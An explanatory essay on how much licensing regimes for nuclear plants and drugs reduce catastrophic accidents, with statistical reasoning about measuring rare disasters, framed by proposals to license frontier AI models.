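# How much licensing regimes reduce catastrophic accidents, and what a frontier AI license could achieve

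## What a license does and why its effect on rare disasters is hard to measure

A licensing regime prohibits an activity or the sale of a product until a public authority has reviewed it and given permission, which the authority can later withdraw. Governments license nuclear power plants, new medicines, many medical devices, aircraft designs and many occupations. Several proposals would add frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, often through a system modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). How much safety to expect from licensing them depends partly on how much the older regimes delivered. That is hard to measure because catastrophes are so rare that even a very good license meant to prevent them has almost no visible effect on the accident record.

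### What sets a license apart

The US Administrative Procedure Act defines a license broadly, to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission". Its definition of licensing covers denying, suspending and revoking that permission as well as granting it. A registration that a firm gets just by filling in a form would qualify under the statute. It does not count as licensing here, because the term is used only where an authority examines the product first and can refuse permission.

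Product licenses are usually more demanding. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation: the regulator makes a firm run tests before it takes the next step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. Without the tests, the regulator's veto would just be a barrier to entry. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, was a disclosure rule because it involved testing but no veto: developers of certain large models had to report test results to the government, but they did not have to wait for an answer.

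Some regimes inspect businesses without requiring permission to open. A labor inspector, for example, can walk into a running factory and fine the owner. Liability applies only after someone is hurt. The injured party sues, and the prospect of paying damages is supposed to make firms careful beforehand.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four things that decide whether liability or regulation does better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the whole harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works poorly for catastrophes because a firm that could not pay for a trillion-dollar loss has little financial reason to guard against anything worse than its own bankruptcy. Licensing can work poorly for them too. In Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability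 and Regulation* (1984), regulation falls short because the regulator does not know enough about the risk, and combining it with liability generally works better than using either alone. Governments do combine them, so a safety record can almost never be attributed to the license alone.

### How a license lowers risk

A licensing authority can prevent accidents by refusing to approve a drug or reactor design it judges too dangerous. It can also require changes during the review, such as a lower dose, an additional cooling pump or a warning on the label. Both depend on reviewers recognizing the danger, so neither addresses a flaw that the tests miss.

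Much of a license's effect may come before any firm applies. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the regulator probably sets a higher bar for launching a product than the firm would set for itself, so firms test more and follow the regulator's prescribed methods more closely. A drug company also has reason to keep a good reputation with the agency, because its future profits depend on approvals for other drugs it is still developing, and a good reputation can improve its chances and shorten the wait. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how well a regime works, since an agency that rejects nothing may be approving applications without scrutiny or may have deterred firms from submitting bad products.

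The last route is withdrawal. After approval, drug regulators can order further trials, collect reports of harm, change the label or take the product off the market. This works well against harms that accumulate patient by patient, but it helps against a single enormous accident only if some warning comes first.

Licensing can also make things worse. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reviews the theoretical reasons. Higher prices and reduced access can push customers toward cheaper, inferior substitutes, and license holders may let their quality slip because they face less competition. So we can't assume that the net effect is positive, let alone large.

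### Efficacy and the break-even probability

The quantity of interest is efficacy, the share of a risk that a regime removes:

f = 1 − (risk with the regime ÷ risk without it)

If a regime cuts the yearly probability of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000, f is 75%. f is zero if the regime has no effect and negative if it increases the risk. Medical researchers use the same ratio to express how well a vaccine protects people. The "risk without it" is difficult to estimate because it is the risk in an otherwise identical world without the regime, which nobody observes. It may be quite different from the risk in the years before the regime began.

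Efficacy matters because it determines how likely a catastrophe must be before the regime is worth having. Let C be the regime's yearly cost, L the loss in a catastrophe and p the yearly probability of a catastrophe without the regime. The regime then prevents an expected loss of p × f × L a year, and it pays for itself when this is at least C. The lowest probability at which it pays is

p* = C ÷ (f × L)

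Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied this arithmetic to the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States added to domestic counterterrorism after September 11, 2001. They put the loss from an attack like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing at about $500 million. If the extra spending removes half the risk, it breaks even only if 300 such attacks a year would otherwise occur. For the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget, they assumed an efficacy of 90%, so it would break even at about six Boston-sized attacks a year. They noted that an efficacy of 50% would nearly double that number. Because these efficacies are assumptions, the method is useful for showing what one would have to believe for the spending to break even, but it can't show whether that belief is true.

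Take an invented case with a rarer and larger loss: a regime that costs $1 billion a year and guards against a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. At an efficacy of 50%, it pays if the yearly probability of catastrophe is at least 0.2%. At 10% the threshold rises to 1%, and at 1% it rises to 10%. Two people who agree completely about the danger can thus disagree fiftyfold about when a license becomes worthwhile. (C should include the value of good products that arrive late or never. Any smaller accidents that the regime prevents along the way belong on the other side of the ledger, and the formula leaves them out.)

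### What a clean record is worth

A natural way to estimate the risk under a license is to count the disasters that have happened under it, but the count is often zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) warns surgeons not to treat a zero count as proof of safety, and recommends a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above about 30.

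If each trial has a probability p of disaster, the chance of no disasters in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives pn ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one disaster more than 95% of the time.

A country that had run 100 reactors for 30 years without a core melt, an accident in which the fuel overheats and melts, would have 3,000 reactor-years of operation. That record would still be compatible with a rate as high as one core melt per 1,000 reactor-years, several times the worldwide average.

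The 3/n limit is an upper bound and a poor estimate of the risk itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper bounds looks cautious but can backfire when they feed into later decisions. A technology that has run 50 times without an accident has an upper bound of 6%, and anyone who compared this with p* would conclude that almost any regime was justified, almost whatever it cost. The paper recommends expressing everything already known about the technology as a probability distribution (a "prior"), updating it with the clean record, and using the whole distribution to make the decision. This is right, and I think most statisticians would agree, but with so few events the answer stays close to whatever the analyst believed at the start.

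### How large a proper test would have to be

The cleanest way to measure f would be to run two groups of reactors side by side, one licensed and one not, and count the accidents in each. Suppose the unlicensed group has one meltdown per 3,700 reactor-years, the worldwide average calculated in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018), and the license halves that rate. By convention, the study should be large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the halving, using a two-sided test with a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference if the license does nothing.

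Baguley's *A quick method for performing power analyses on Poisson counts* suggests taking the square roots of the two counts and treating them as normally distributed. This works because the square root of a count of rare, independent events has a standard deviation of about 0.5 whatever the average count, so the difference between two square roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71. If the unlicensed group expects m accidents and the licensed group m/2, the square roots differ on average by 0.29 × √m. The two conventional standards together require this difference to be 2.8 standard deviations, or 1.98, so √m must be about 6.8 and m about 46.

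A study of this size therefore needs 46 expected core melts in the unlicensed group and 23 in the licensed one. At one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years in the unlicensed group, each group needs about 170,000 reactor-years. All the world's power reactors together had accumulated 20,551 reactor-years as of January 17, 2026, according to the reactor database of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The two groups together would need more than 16 times as much, which the 415 reactors in operation would take about 800 years to accumulate.

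A formula for comparing two rates that Cundill and Alexander (2015), in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, give yields almost the same answer, 47 accidents, and shows how quickly the requirement grows as the effect shrinks:

| True efficacy of the license | Expected accidents needed in the unlicensed group | Reactor-years needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 39,000 |
| 50% | 47 | 170,000 |
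| 25% | 220 | 810,000 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 5.5 million |

Even a license that prevented every core melt would be hard to prove effective. If the world's 20,551 reactor-years were split equally between licensed and unlicensed reactors, the expected number of core melts in the unlicensed half would be 2.8. With none in the licensed half, there would have to be at least six in the unlicensed half for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the chance of that is about 6%.

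All of this assumes that accidents happen independently, which makes the test look better than it is. One tsunami destroyed three reactors at Fukushima in 2011, so Rose and Sweeting count them as a single accident.

### Four substitutes and their biases

Because the direct test isn't feasible, researchers use weaker comparisons. The simplest compares accident rates before and after a licensing law. This can mislead because legislatures tend to act after disasters. Suppose a technology causes one serious accident per decade on average, with no trend. Two happen in one decade by chance, and parliament responds with a licensing law that has no effect. The expected number of accidents in the next decade is still one, so the law appears to be 50% effective, and there is a 74% chance that the next decade has fewer accidents than the last.

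Around the time a license is introduced, designs also get safer, operators learn, and people frightened by a disaster take more care even without a law. Mueller and Stewart note that passengers, not new government programs, stopped the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009. Someone comparing outcomes before and after the programs began would credit them with both rescues. These biases mostly make a license look more effective than it is.

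Comparing two jurisdictions in the same years removes shared trends but brings in every other difference between the places. Historians long pointed to Sweden, which trained its midwives early and had fewer deaths in childbirth than several other industrial countries. But Anderson and colleagues object that such studies do not separate the effect of midwives from the effects of antiseptics and nutrition, and that countries recorded maternal deaths differently. Leakage biases the comparison against the strict license. A manufacturer that redesigns a product to satisfy a strict regulator will often sell the same product in the lenient country, so the lenient country looks safe without a strict license.

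The two comparisons are much stronger in combination, as research on American midwifery laws shows. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require midwives to hold a license, at different times. Anderson and colleagues compared changes in maternal deaths between states that had adopted the requirement and states that had not, allowing for fixed differences between states and for nationwide trends. They found that licensing cut maternal mortality by 7% to 8%. The most worrying rival explanation was the spread of antiseptic technique, so they also looked at deaths from sepsis and tetanus unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced as states adopted licensing. They found no sign that hygiene explained the result.

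This is about as convincing as evidence on licensing gets, and it was possible because maternal deaths were so common. In the early twentieth century, roughly 700 American women died for every 100,000 live births. By the formula above, a simple two-group test for an effect of 7.5% needs around 2,700 expected deaths per group, or 385,000 births, and four decades of state records easily cover that many. Reactor meltdowns have been too rare for a similar test.

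Researchers can get larger numbers by counting near misses, events that would have become serious accidents if further failures had occurred. If near misses are 100 times as frequent as core melts, the 170,000 reactor-years needed per group fall to 1,700, which a fleet of 100 reactors completes in 17 years. This method assumes that the license reduces near misses and disasters in the same proportion, but a regime that is good at eliminating routine valve failures could easily be useless against a tsunami.

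Counts of lesser events also depend on which events get reported and recorded. Rose and Sweeting had too few core melts to tell whether reactor operators learn from experience, so they used published lists of smaller accidents and incidents. The list they used to compare countries had 54 events at American reactors, while the rate in the rest of the world predicted about 15. They could not determine whether American reactors fail more often or whether their failures are more often made public. The choice of list also affected the results. A list compiled by The Guardian showed no sign of learning in their first look at the data, while a longer one by the energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool suggested a small improvement. The problem is worse for judging a license, because licenses usually come with a duty to report, which can raise the count even when safety improves.

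The remaining substitute is to compare applicants who faced stricter and more lenient reviews within one regime. The midwifery laws varied widely in strictness. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence, while California required a diploma and an examination. For products, the usual bias in this comparison is selection, because regulators give the riskiest products the strictest review. Those products can then have more accidents than leniently reviewed ones even when the extra scrutiny helps.

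Policymakers also want to know what introducing a license would do, but strictness studies measure only the effect of tightening an existing regime. Anderson and colleagues stress that the two effects may be quite different. The first precautions are often the most effective. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping center security in which the cheapest measure, reporting suspicious packages, cut risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrances, which was costly and inconvenient, cut it by only 15%. A study comparing centers with and without bag searches would have measured only the 15% reduction. Similarly, a license could reduce risk a great deal even if studies find that stricter review adds little.

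## Nuclear power plant licensing

Building or running a commercial power reactor in the United States requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. Serious near misses at American reactors have become far rarer since about 1980. The review before startup can't explain most of that change, because reactors that were already licensed improved greatly while they were running. Inspections, new rules, pressure from other companies and experience after approval probably mattered more. Researchers have had limited success in separating the effects of these influences.

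### What a reactor license requires

Almost every American reactor now in operation got its license in two steps. The company first applied for a construction permit and submitted a preliminary safety analysis report. During construction, it applied for an operating license and submitted the final version of that report. These reports include the design, a plan for checking the quality of materials and equipment, proposed limits on how the plant would run, and a safety analysis (Benson 2022, *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*).

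When the regulator's staff found a report incomplete or a design inadequate, they asked for amendments, which could require physical changes to the plant. Reactors in Benson's data averaged about 21 amendments to the preliminary report and 31 to the final one. A company could refuse and hope that the commissioners would approve the license anyway, but in practice companies complied. Benson found no case in which the regulator rejected an application, but utilities dropped plans for reactors at Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York City after the staff indicated that a license was unlikely.

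After receiving its operating license, the company must stay within the license's technical limits, such as how long the reactor may run with an emergency pump out of order, and must report violations and failures of safety equipment. The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating plant and sends specialists to join them. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the country's 95 reactors had the top rating for 2025, and even these get thousands of inspection hours each.

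The NRC can also order a plant to make changes or shut down. In the 1970s its predecessor wrote new criteria for emergency cooling systems and applied them to reactors that already had licenses, which Benson calls a rare step for a major new requirement. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

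A reactor's core damage frequency is the estimated yearly probability that its fuel overheats and is damaged. Engineers calculate it by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and follow each one through the safety systems that would have to work. For each path that ends in damaged fuel, they multiply the yearly frequency of the starting event by the probability of each failure along the way. They then add the results to get the core damage frequency.

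Suppose a plant has a 3% chance of losing grid power in a given year, each of its two diesel generators fails 2% of the time, and if both fail there is a 20% chance that nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. If the generators fail independently, the chance of the fuel overheating this way is 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 2.4 in a million per year. But two generators in the same building may share a fuel supply and a maintenance crew, and one flood could disable both. If one generator failure in twenty has a cause that disables both, the chance more than triples, to about 8 in a million. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the analyst has thought about common causes.

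Damaged fuel does not always cause a public catastrophe. Fuller assessments also calculate whether the containment building would keep the radioactive material in, and how many people a release would harm. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material, whereas Chernobyl had no such building and radioactive material from the reactor spread across Europe.

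In 1975 the NRC published WASH-1400, the first large assessment of this kind. It put the core damage frequency of a typical American reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) traces the later estimates. An NRC study of five reactors in 1990 estimated an average of about 1 in 11,000. In 2008 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, put the figure for American plants at 1 in 50,000 and reported that it had been falling since 1992 as companies made safety improvements.

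These calculations cover only the accident paths in the model. In 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around a wall seal and set fire to the cables. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Almost half a century later, the NRC's standard risk model for Browns Ferry still left out fires and floods inside the plant, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (2024). The analysts did not expect the omission to affect their assessment of a valve fault, and they may well have been right. But it would matter a great deal if someone took the model's total as the plant's true risk.

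### Counting the meltdowns that happened

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque count 10 core melts in about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide up to 2011, or one per 1,450 reactor-years. That rate is about 35 times EPRI's estimate for American plants. Their count includes partial melts and melts that released nothing outside the plant. They argue that this broad definition suits a comparison with core damage frequency, which covers the same kinds of accident, and gives them more data.

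Rose and Sweeting's average of one per 3,700 reactor-years is lower because they count only four melts, which occurred near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967 and at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They leave out military, research and experimental reactors, including a demonstration breeder reactor that melted in Monroe, Michigan, in 1966. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 1,442 reactor-years to one per 13,548. Both studies treat Fukushima as one accident. Counting its three melted reactors separately would have raised Rose and Sweeting's average to one per 2,500.

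Even the lowest rate in Rose and Sweeting's interval is higher than WASH-1400's 1 in 20,000. But their worldwide count mixes different designs and very different regulators, so it doesn't show that the American calculations failed. American power reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years by the end of 2011, with one melt on Rose and Sweeting's definition. At WASH-1400's rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 17%, so the one melt is only weak evidence that the rate was too low.

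The worldwide average also treats a reactor of 1960 and one of 2010 as equally dangerous. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque try letting the rate change exponentially over time. Most of the melts happened early, when there were few reactors, so the fitted rate falls by about 11% a year and reaches 1 in 31,000 by 2011. This is close to what the industry calculates:

| Source | Basis | Core melts per reactor-year |
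|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400 (1975) | Calculation for typical American reactors | 1 in 20,000 |
| NRC (1990) | Calculation for five American reactors | 1 in 11,000 |
| EPRI (2008) | Calculation for American reactors | 1 in 50,000 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 melts worldwide, constant rate | 1 in 1,450 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 melts worldwide, constant rate | 1 in 3,700 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 melts worldwide, falling rate, estimate for 2011 | 1 in 31,000 |

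The agreement between the falling rate and the industry's figure offers little reassurance, because one accident can change the falling-rate estimate so much that it is of little use for predicting the next decade. Adding Fukushima to the data raised the constant-rate model's estimate by 8% but more than tripled the falling-rate model's. In the model that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer, which gives recent years more weight, Fukushima raised the estimated risk tenfold.

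Smaller events also suggest a slower improvement. Using a list that includes minor accidents, Rose and Sweeting estimate that the worldwide rate of incidents and accidents fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, a drop of 60%. The falling-rate model for core melts implies a drop of more than 99% over the same years. Companies may have become much better at stopping small failures from growing into large ones, but it seems at least as likely that the model, an exponential curve fitted to ten events, exaggerates the trend.

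### The near-miss record

In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The two plants had similar reactors from the same manufacturer, but nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from the event. The official inquiry into the 1979 accident concluded that the industry and the NRC needed to evaluate operating experience systematically. An expert review of WASH-1400 had made a similar recommendation in 1978. The NRC responded with the Accident Sequence Precursor program, which has since analyzed events going back to 1969.

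The program's analysts start from the reports that companies must file, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains their method. For an event such as a sudden shutdown, they calculate the probability that core damage would have followed, given what had already gone wrong. For a component that was broken but not needed at the time, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

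The imaginary plant with two diesel generators shows how an event can reach that level. If the plant loses grid power while one generator is out of service, core damage occurs if the other generator fails (a 2% chance) and power isn't restored in time (a 20% chance). The conditional probability of core damage is therefore 0.4%, or 4 in 1,000. In 1996 the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina lost grid power with a generator unavailable, and the NRC estimated this probability at 2 in 1,000.

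The NRC has identified 57 significant precursors. The table groups them by period and adds up the probability that each would lead to a core melt, to estimate roughly how many melts such events would have caused on average. Three Mile Island is not among them because its core did melt.

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of core damage probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 | 1.00 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 | 0.04 |
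| 1990–1999 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 2000–2009 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 2010–2023 | 0 | 0 |

In the 1970s, the American industry had one core melt, plus serious near misses whose estimated probabilities of a core melt add up to about one. Since 1980 the near-miss total has been about 0.06, although the period is four times as long and the fleet has been larger. The Browns Ferry fire (40%) and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California (30%) account for most of the early total. The NRC notes that the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have overstated some risks, and that its early screening missed some failures of single components. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the drop.

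The more recent record is roughly flat. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 74 precursors of all sizes over the ten years through 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the program's history. Two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Precursors involving diesel generators had increased, with 16 in three years, matching the previous record. The NRC released its latest update, the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), on June 16, 2026.

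The NRC found a statistically significant decline in precursors for 2014 to 2023 (p = 0.01), but no significant decline for 2015 to 2024 (p = 0.6). It takes the absence of any increase as a sign that its oversight and licensing remain effective, but the count would also be flat if its oversight made no difference.

### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

The last significant precursor was at Davis-Besse again. In 2001 the NRC's staff suspected that the nozzles through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel were cracked and leaking, and drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection. According to NIRS, an antinuclear campaign group, the agency shelved the order and let the plant run until February 16, 2002. When the company inspected the nozzles, it found the cracks, and also found that boric acid from the leaking coolant had eaten a hole through 6¾ inches of carbon steel. A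 stainless steel liner 3/16 of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge, was holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

If the liner had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency cooling. The NRC's later analysis found that debris could have blocked the sump that recirculates the cooling water, and that some emergency pumps might have failed. It estimated the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

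Davis-Besse passed its design review in the 1970s, but that review could not have revealed a hole that formed decades later. Only inspection and the NRC's power to close the plant could protect against it, and the agency hesitated to use that power when a shutdown would have been expensive for the company. Still, the inspection was scheduled only because the NRC was concerned about cracks. The plant accounts for seven of the 57 significant precursors and kept its license throughout.

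An independent commission of the Japanese parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima plant's regulator and its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a wave could rise above 15 meters there, but the main reactor buildings stood only about 10 meters above the sea. The company put off building defenses, and the regulator did not order any. On March 11, 2011, a wave of about that size flooded the emergency generators, and the cores of three reactors melted.

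The Japanese regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Congress had split up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s to remove the same conflict of interest, so Fukushima is weaker evidence about the American system than about licensing in general. Even so, all the plants at Fukushima were lawfully licensed. Their licenses may have reduced the risk from broken pipes and failed valves, but they removed almost none of the risk from a large tsunami.

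### Tests of stricter oversight

Core melts are too rare for a direct test of licensing, so researchers have compared minor incidents at reactors that all had licenses.

Benson's study is the most direct test of the licensing review itself. It counts the event reports that operators filed each month for 115 American reactors from 1984, when the NRC standardized its reporting rules, to 2020. Benson compared reactors of similar age in the same year, adjusting for size, ownership, state politics and builders' experience. A 1% longer operating license review was associated with 0.4% fewer reports. Reviews averaged 21 months before a 1971 court ruling made the regulator carry out its own environmental assessments, and 82 months for applications filed afterward. Benson estimates that a difference of that size is associated with 42% fewer reports.

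If the relationship is causal, nearly four times as much review prevents 42% of minor incidents. Benson does not claim that it is causal. Companies were still building their plants during the review, so a long review may reflect a slow builder. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, for example, the company suspended construction after it had applied for the license. When Benson adjusted for construction time and cost, the result hardly changed. But five other measures of scrutiny, including the length of the construction permit review and the number of amendments, showed no relationship with later incidents. Benson suggests that amendments may have brought poor designs up to the standard of the rest, which would hide their benefit.

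Because the comparison relies on differences between reactors, it also cannot measure the effect of rules that applied to all of them, such as the regulator's requirement for better emergency cooling. These rules may be the most valuable part of licensing.

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. The sales changed the owners' incentives but left the license the same. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. She found that safety improved after the sales, although many people had feared that the new owners would cut corners. The measures included fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation doses and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction.

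In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai reanalyzed the unplanned shutdowns after correcting several problems with data and method, and found a much smaller improvement. When they left out 2008 and 2009, it was no longer statistically significant. Their results still support the more modest finding that the profit motive did not make American plants less safe. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) explains the result by the cost of downtime, since a company that sells power at market prices loses a lot of money when its plant is closed. The threat of closure depends on a strong regulator, and Hausman considers owners' private incentive inadequate without one because the law limits their liability for a catastrophe.

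All of these studies depend on companies reporting their own failures, and the number of reports can be misleading. In *Are older nuclear reactors less safe?*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) analyzed more than 19,000 events at France's 58 reactors, which all had the same owner and regulator. Total reports rose over the years, partly because the regulator kept widening the reporting requirements. Automatic shutdowns, which nobody can hide because the plant stops producing electricity, fell steadily over the same period. Someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that French plants were becoming more dangerous.

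To get around this, Bizet and colleagues focused on events that cannot go unnoticed, from 1997 to 2015, when the criteria for reporting them did not change. In the oldest group of reactors, an additional year of age was associated with 15% more automatic shutdowns in 1997 but only 6% more in 2014. The company had apparently become better at managing old equipment. The French regulator's reviews may have helped, since it examines every reactor thoroughly once a decade and requires safety investments as a condition of continued operation. But Bizet and colleagues could not separate the effect of those reviews from the company's own learning. They also found that local differences in detecting and reporting events explain a significant part of the variation in the full data.

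That is a problem for Benson's result too. Operators who went through a long and hostile review might have become more careful about safety, or more careful about what they put in writing. Anyone repeating the study could check which by looking only at automatic shutdowns.

### Regulation, self-policing and experience

In Benson's data, the typical American reactor had about five event reports a month in the mid-1980s and has had about one every three months since 2001. The improvement happened within individual reactors, with the same reactor having 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. Reactors that started up later did no better than older ones at any given time. If stricter design reviews had driven the improvement, the later reactors should have been safer from the start.

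The remaining candidates are hard to separate because several were introduced at about the same time. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC imposed new requirements on equipment, training and control rooms. In the year of the accident, the utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect each plant and grades it confidentially. The companies had a strong motive to police each other, since another meltdown anywhere in the country could have closed all of their plants. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, report reductions in the risk of unplanned outages after the accident, but comparing the years before and after it cannot separate the NRC's effect from INPO's.

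INPO's peer pressure worked better with a regulator behind it. INPO had criticized Peach Bottom repeatedly before 1987 without getting the company to change, but it gained much more influence over the company's management once the NRC had closed the plant. The two organizations therefore share the credit for what INPO's inspections achieved.

Experience must also account for part of the improvement. New machinery tends to fail often until operators find the faults in its design and manufacture, and many American reactors were new in the 1970s. Davis-Besse had three significant precursors in 1977, the year it started up. Operators seem to learn mostly from plants like their own. Benson also found that a reactor had about 5% more event reports when reactors of nearly identical design had 10% more, while event reports at reactors in the same broad family hardly rose or fell together.

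But steady learning does not fit the timing very well. Significant precursors fell from 21 in 1977 to 1979 to seven in 1980 to 1983. This sharp drop looks more like a reaction to Three Mile Island by the NRC and the companies together. The large drop in event reports around 2000 had some other cause. Benson found no change in the reporting rules that could explain it, and it came when many reactors were changing owners and becoming more reliable.

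The evidence does not establish how much nuclear licensing as a whole reduces catastrophic accidents. A reduction of 50% would fit the evidence, and so would 90%. A reduction near zero is hard to believe, because limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent the worst accidents and because the NRC forced changes on plants already in operation. Most of the observed effect, however, comes from continuing oversight of licensed plants. There is much less evidence that the review before startup prevented accidents, partly because the available methods would not detect its largest benefits.

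### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The US government is now trying to make nuclear licensing faster. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, requires the NRC to regulate efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. It also requires the agency to update its mission statement, one of many steps tracked by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group for new reactors. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, went further. It set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors and directed the NRC to revise its oversight of existing ones to reduce "unnecessary burdens". It also directed the agency to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm.

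The NRC has since streamlined the mandatory hearings for reactor licenses and made public participation earlier, according to LexBlog's *Up & Atom*, a legal blog. It has also finalized a new licensing framework, Part 53. More than 500 employees, including senior technical experts, left the agency in 2025, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Marlin, 2026), a post on an industry forum. If that is right, the departures may matter more than the new procedures, because the quality of a review depends on the reviewers.

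According to the executive order, the NRC has tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without properly weighing the drawbacks of doing so. Whether that is right depends heavily on how large the remaining risk is. At EPRI's rate, 95 reactors would average one core melt about every 530 years, and doubling the risk might be acceptable in exchange for a large amount of clean electricity. Doubling it would be reckless if the same reactors melted down at the worldwide average that Rose and Sweeting calculated, which works out to one core melt about every 39 years.

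If the reforms weaken safety, the NRC should be able to detect it from near-miss counts long before any meltdown, but only if the change is large. There have recently been about 7.4 near misses (precursors) a year. The power calculation used for core melts implies that detecting a doubling would take about three years of data before the reforms and three years after. Detecting a 25% increase would take about 38 years on each side.

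## Drug approval

New drugs are a better test of licensing than reactors, because regulators approve dozens every year and their side effects are common enough to measure. Approval works very well against drugs that poison people quickly, but much less well against drugs that raise the rate of an already common illness. Most researchers have studied how strict or fast the review should be, but the evidence on whether to require approval at all comes mainly from two disasters, one in 1937 and one around 1960.

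### How a drug reaches the market

A company first tests a candidate drug in cells and animals to learn which organs it damages and at what dose. In the United States, the company then needs the FDA's consent to test it in people. These trials have three phases. In phase I, a small group, usually of healthy volunteers, takes rising doses so that researchers can see how much the body tolerates. In phase II, patients with the disease take the drug to show whether it seems to work and at what dose. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in much larger groups, often several thousand people.

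The company submits all the results to the FDA, which has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. Of 302 new drugs whose makers first applied between 2000 and 2012, the FDA approved half on the first attempt and almost three quarters eventually. Monitoring continues after approval. According to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, 97 of the 110 drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 had at least one required follow-up study.

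Most dangerous candidates disappear long before the FDA decides whether to allow sales:

| Stage | Sample | Stopped for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Formal animal tests before the first human dose | 198 AstraZeneca candidates, 2001–2010 | 48 (24%) |
| Late-stage trials | 640 drugs that entered them in 1998–2008 | 59 (9%) |
| After approval | 222 drugs approved in 2001–2010 | 3 withdrawn (1.4%) |

The first row comes from *Reducing attrition in drug development* (Roberts, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2014) and the second from *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2016). In those late-stage trials, more than three times as many drugs failed for lack of benefit as for safety problems. The two rows cover different drugs, so they do not follow one group from start to finish.

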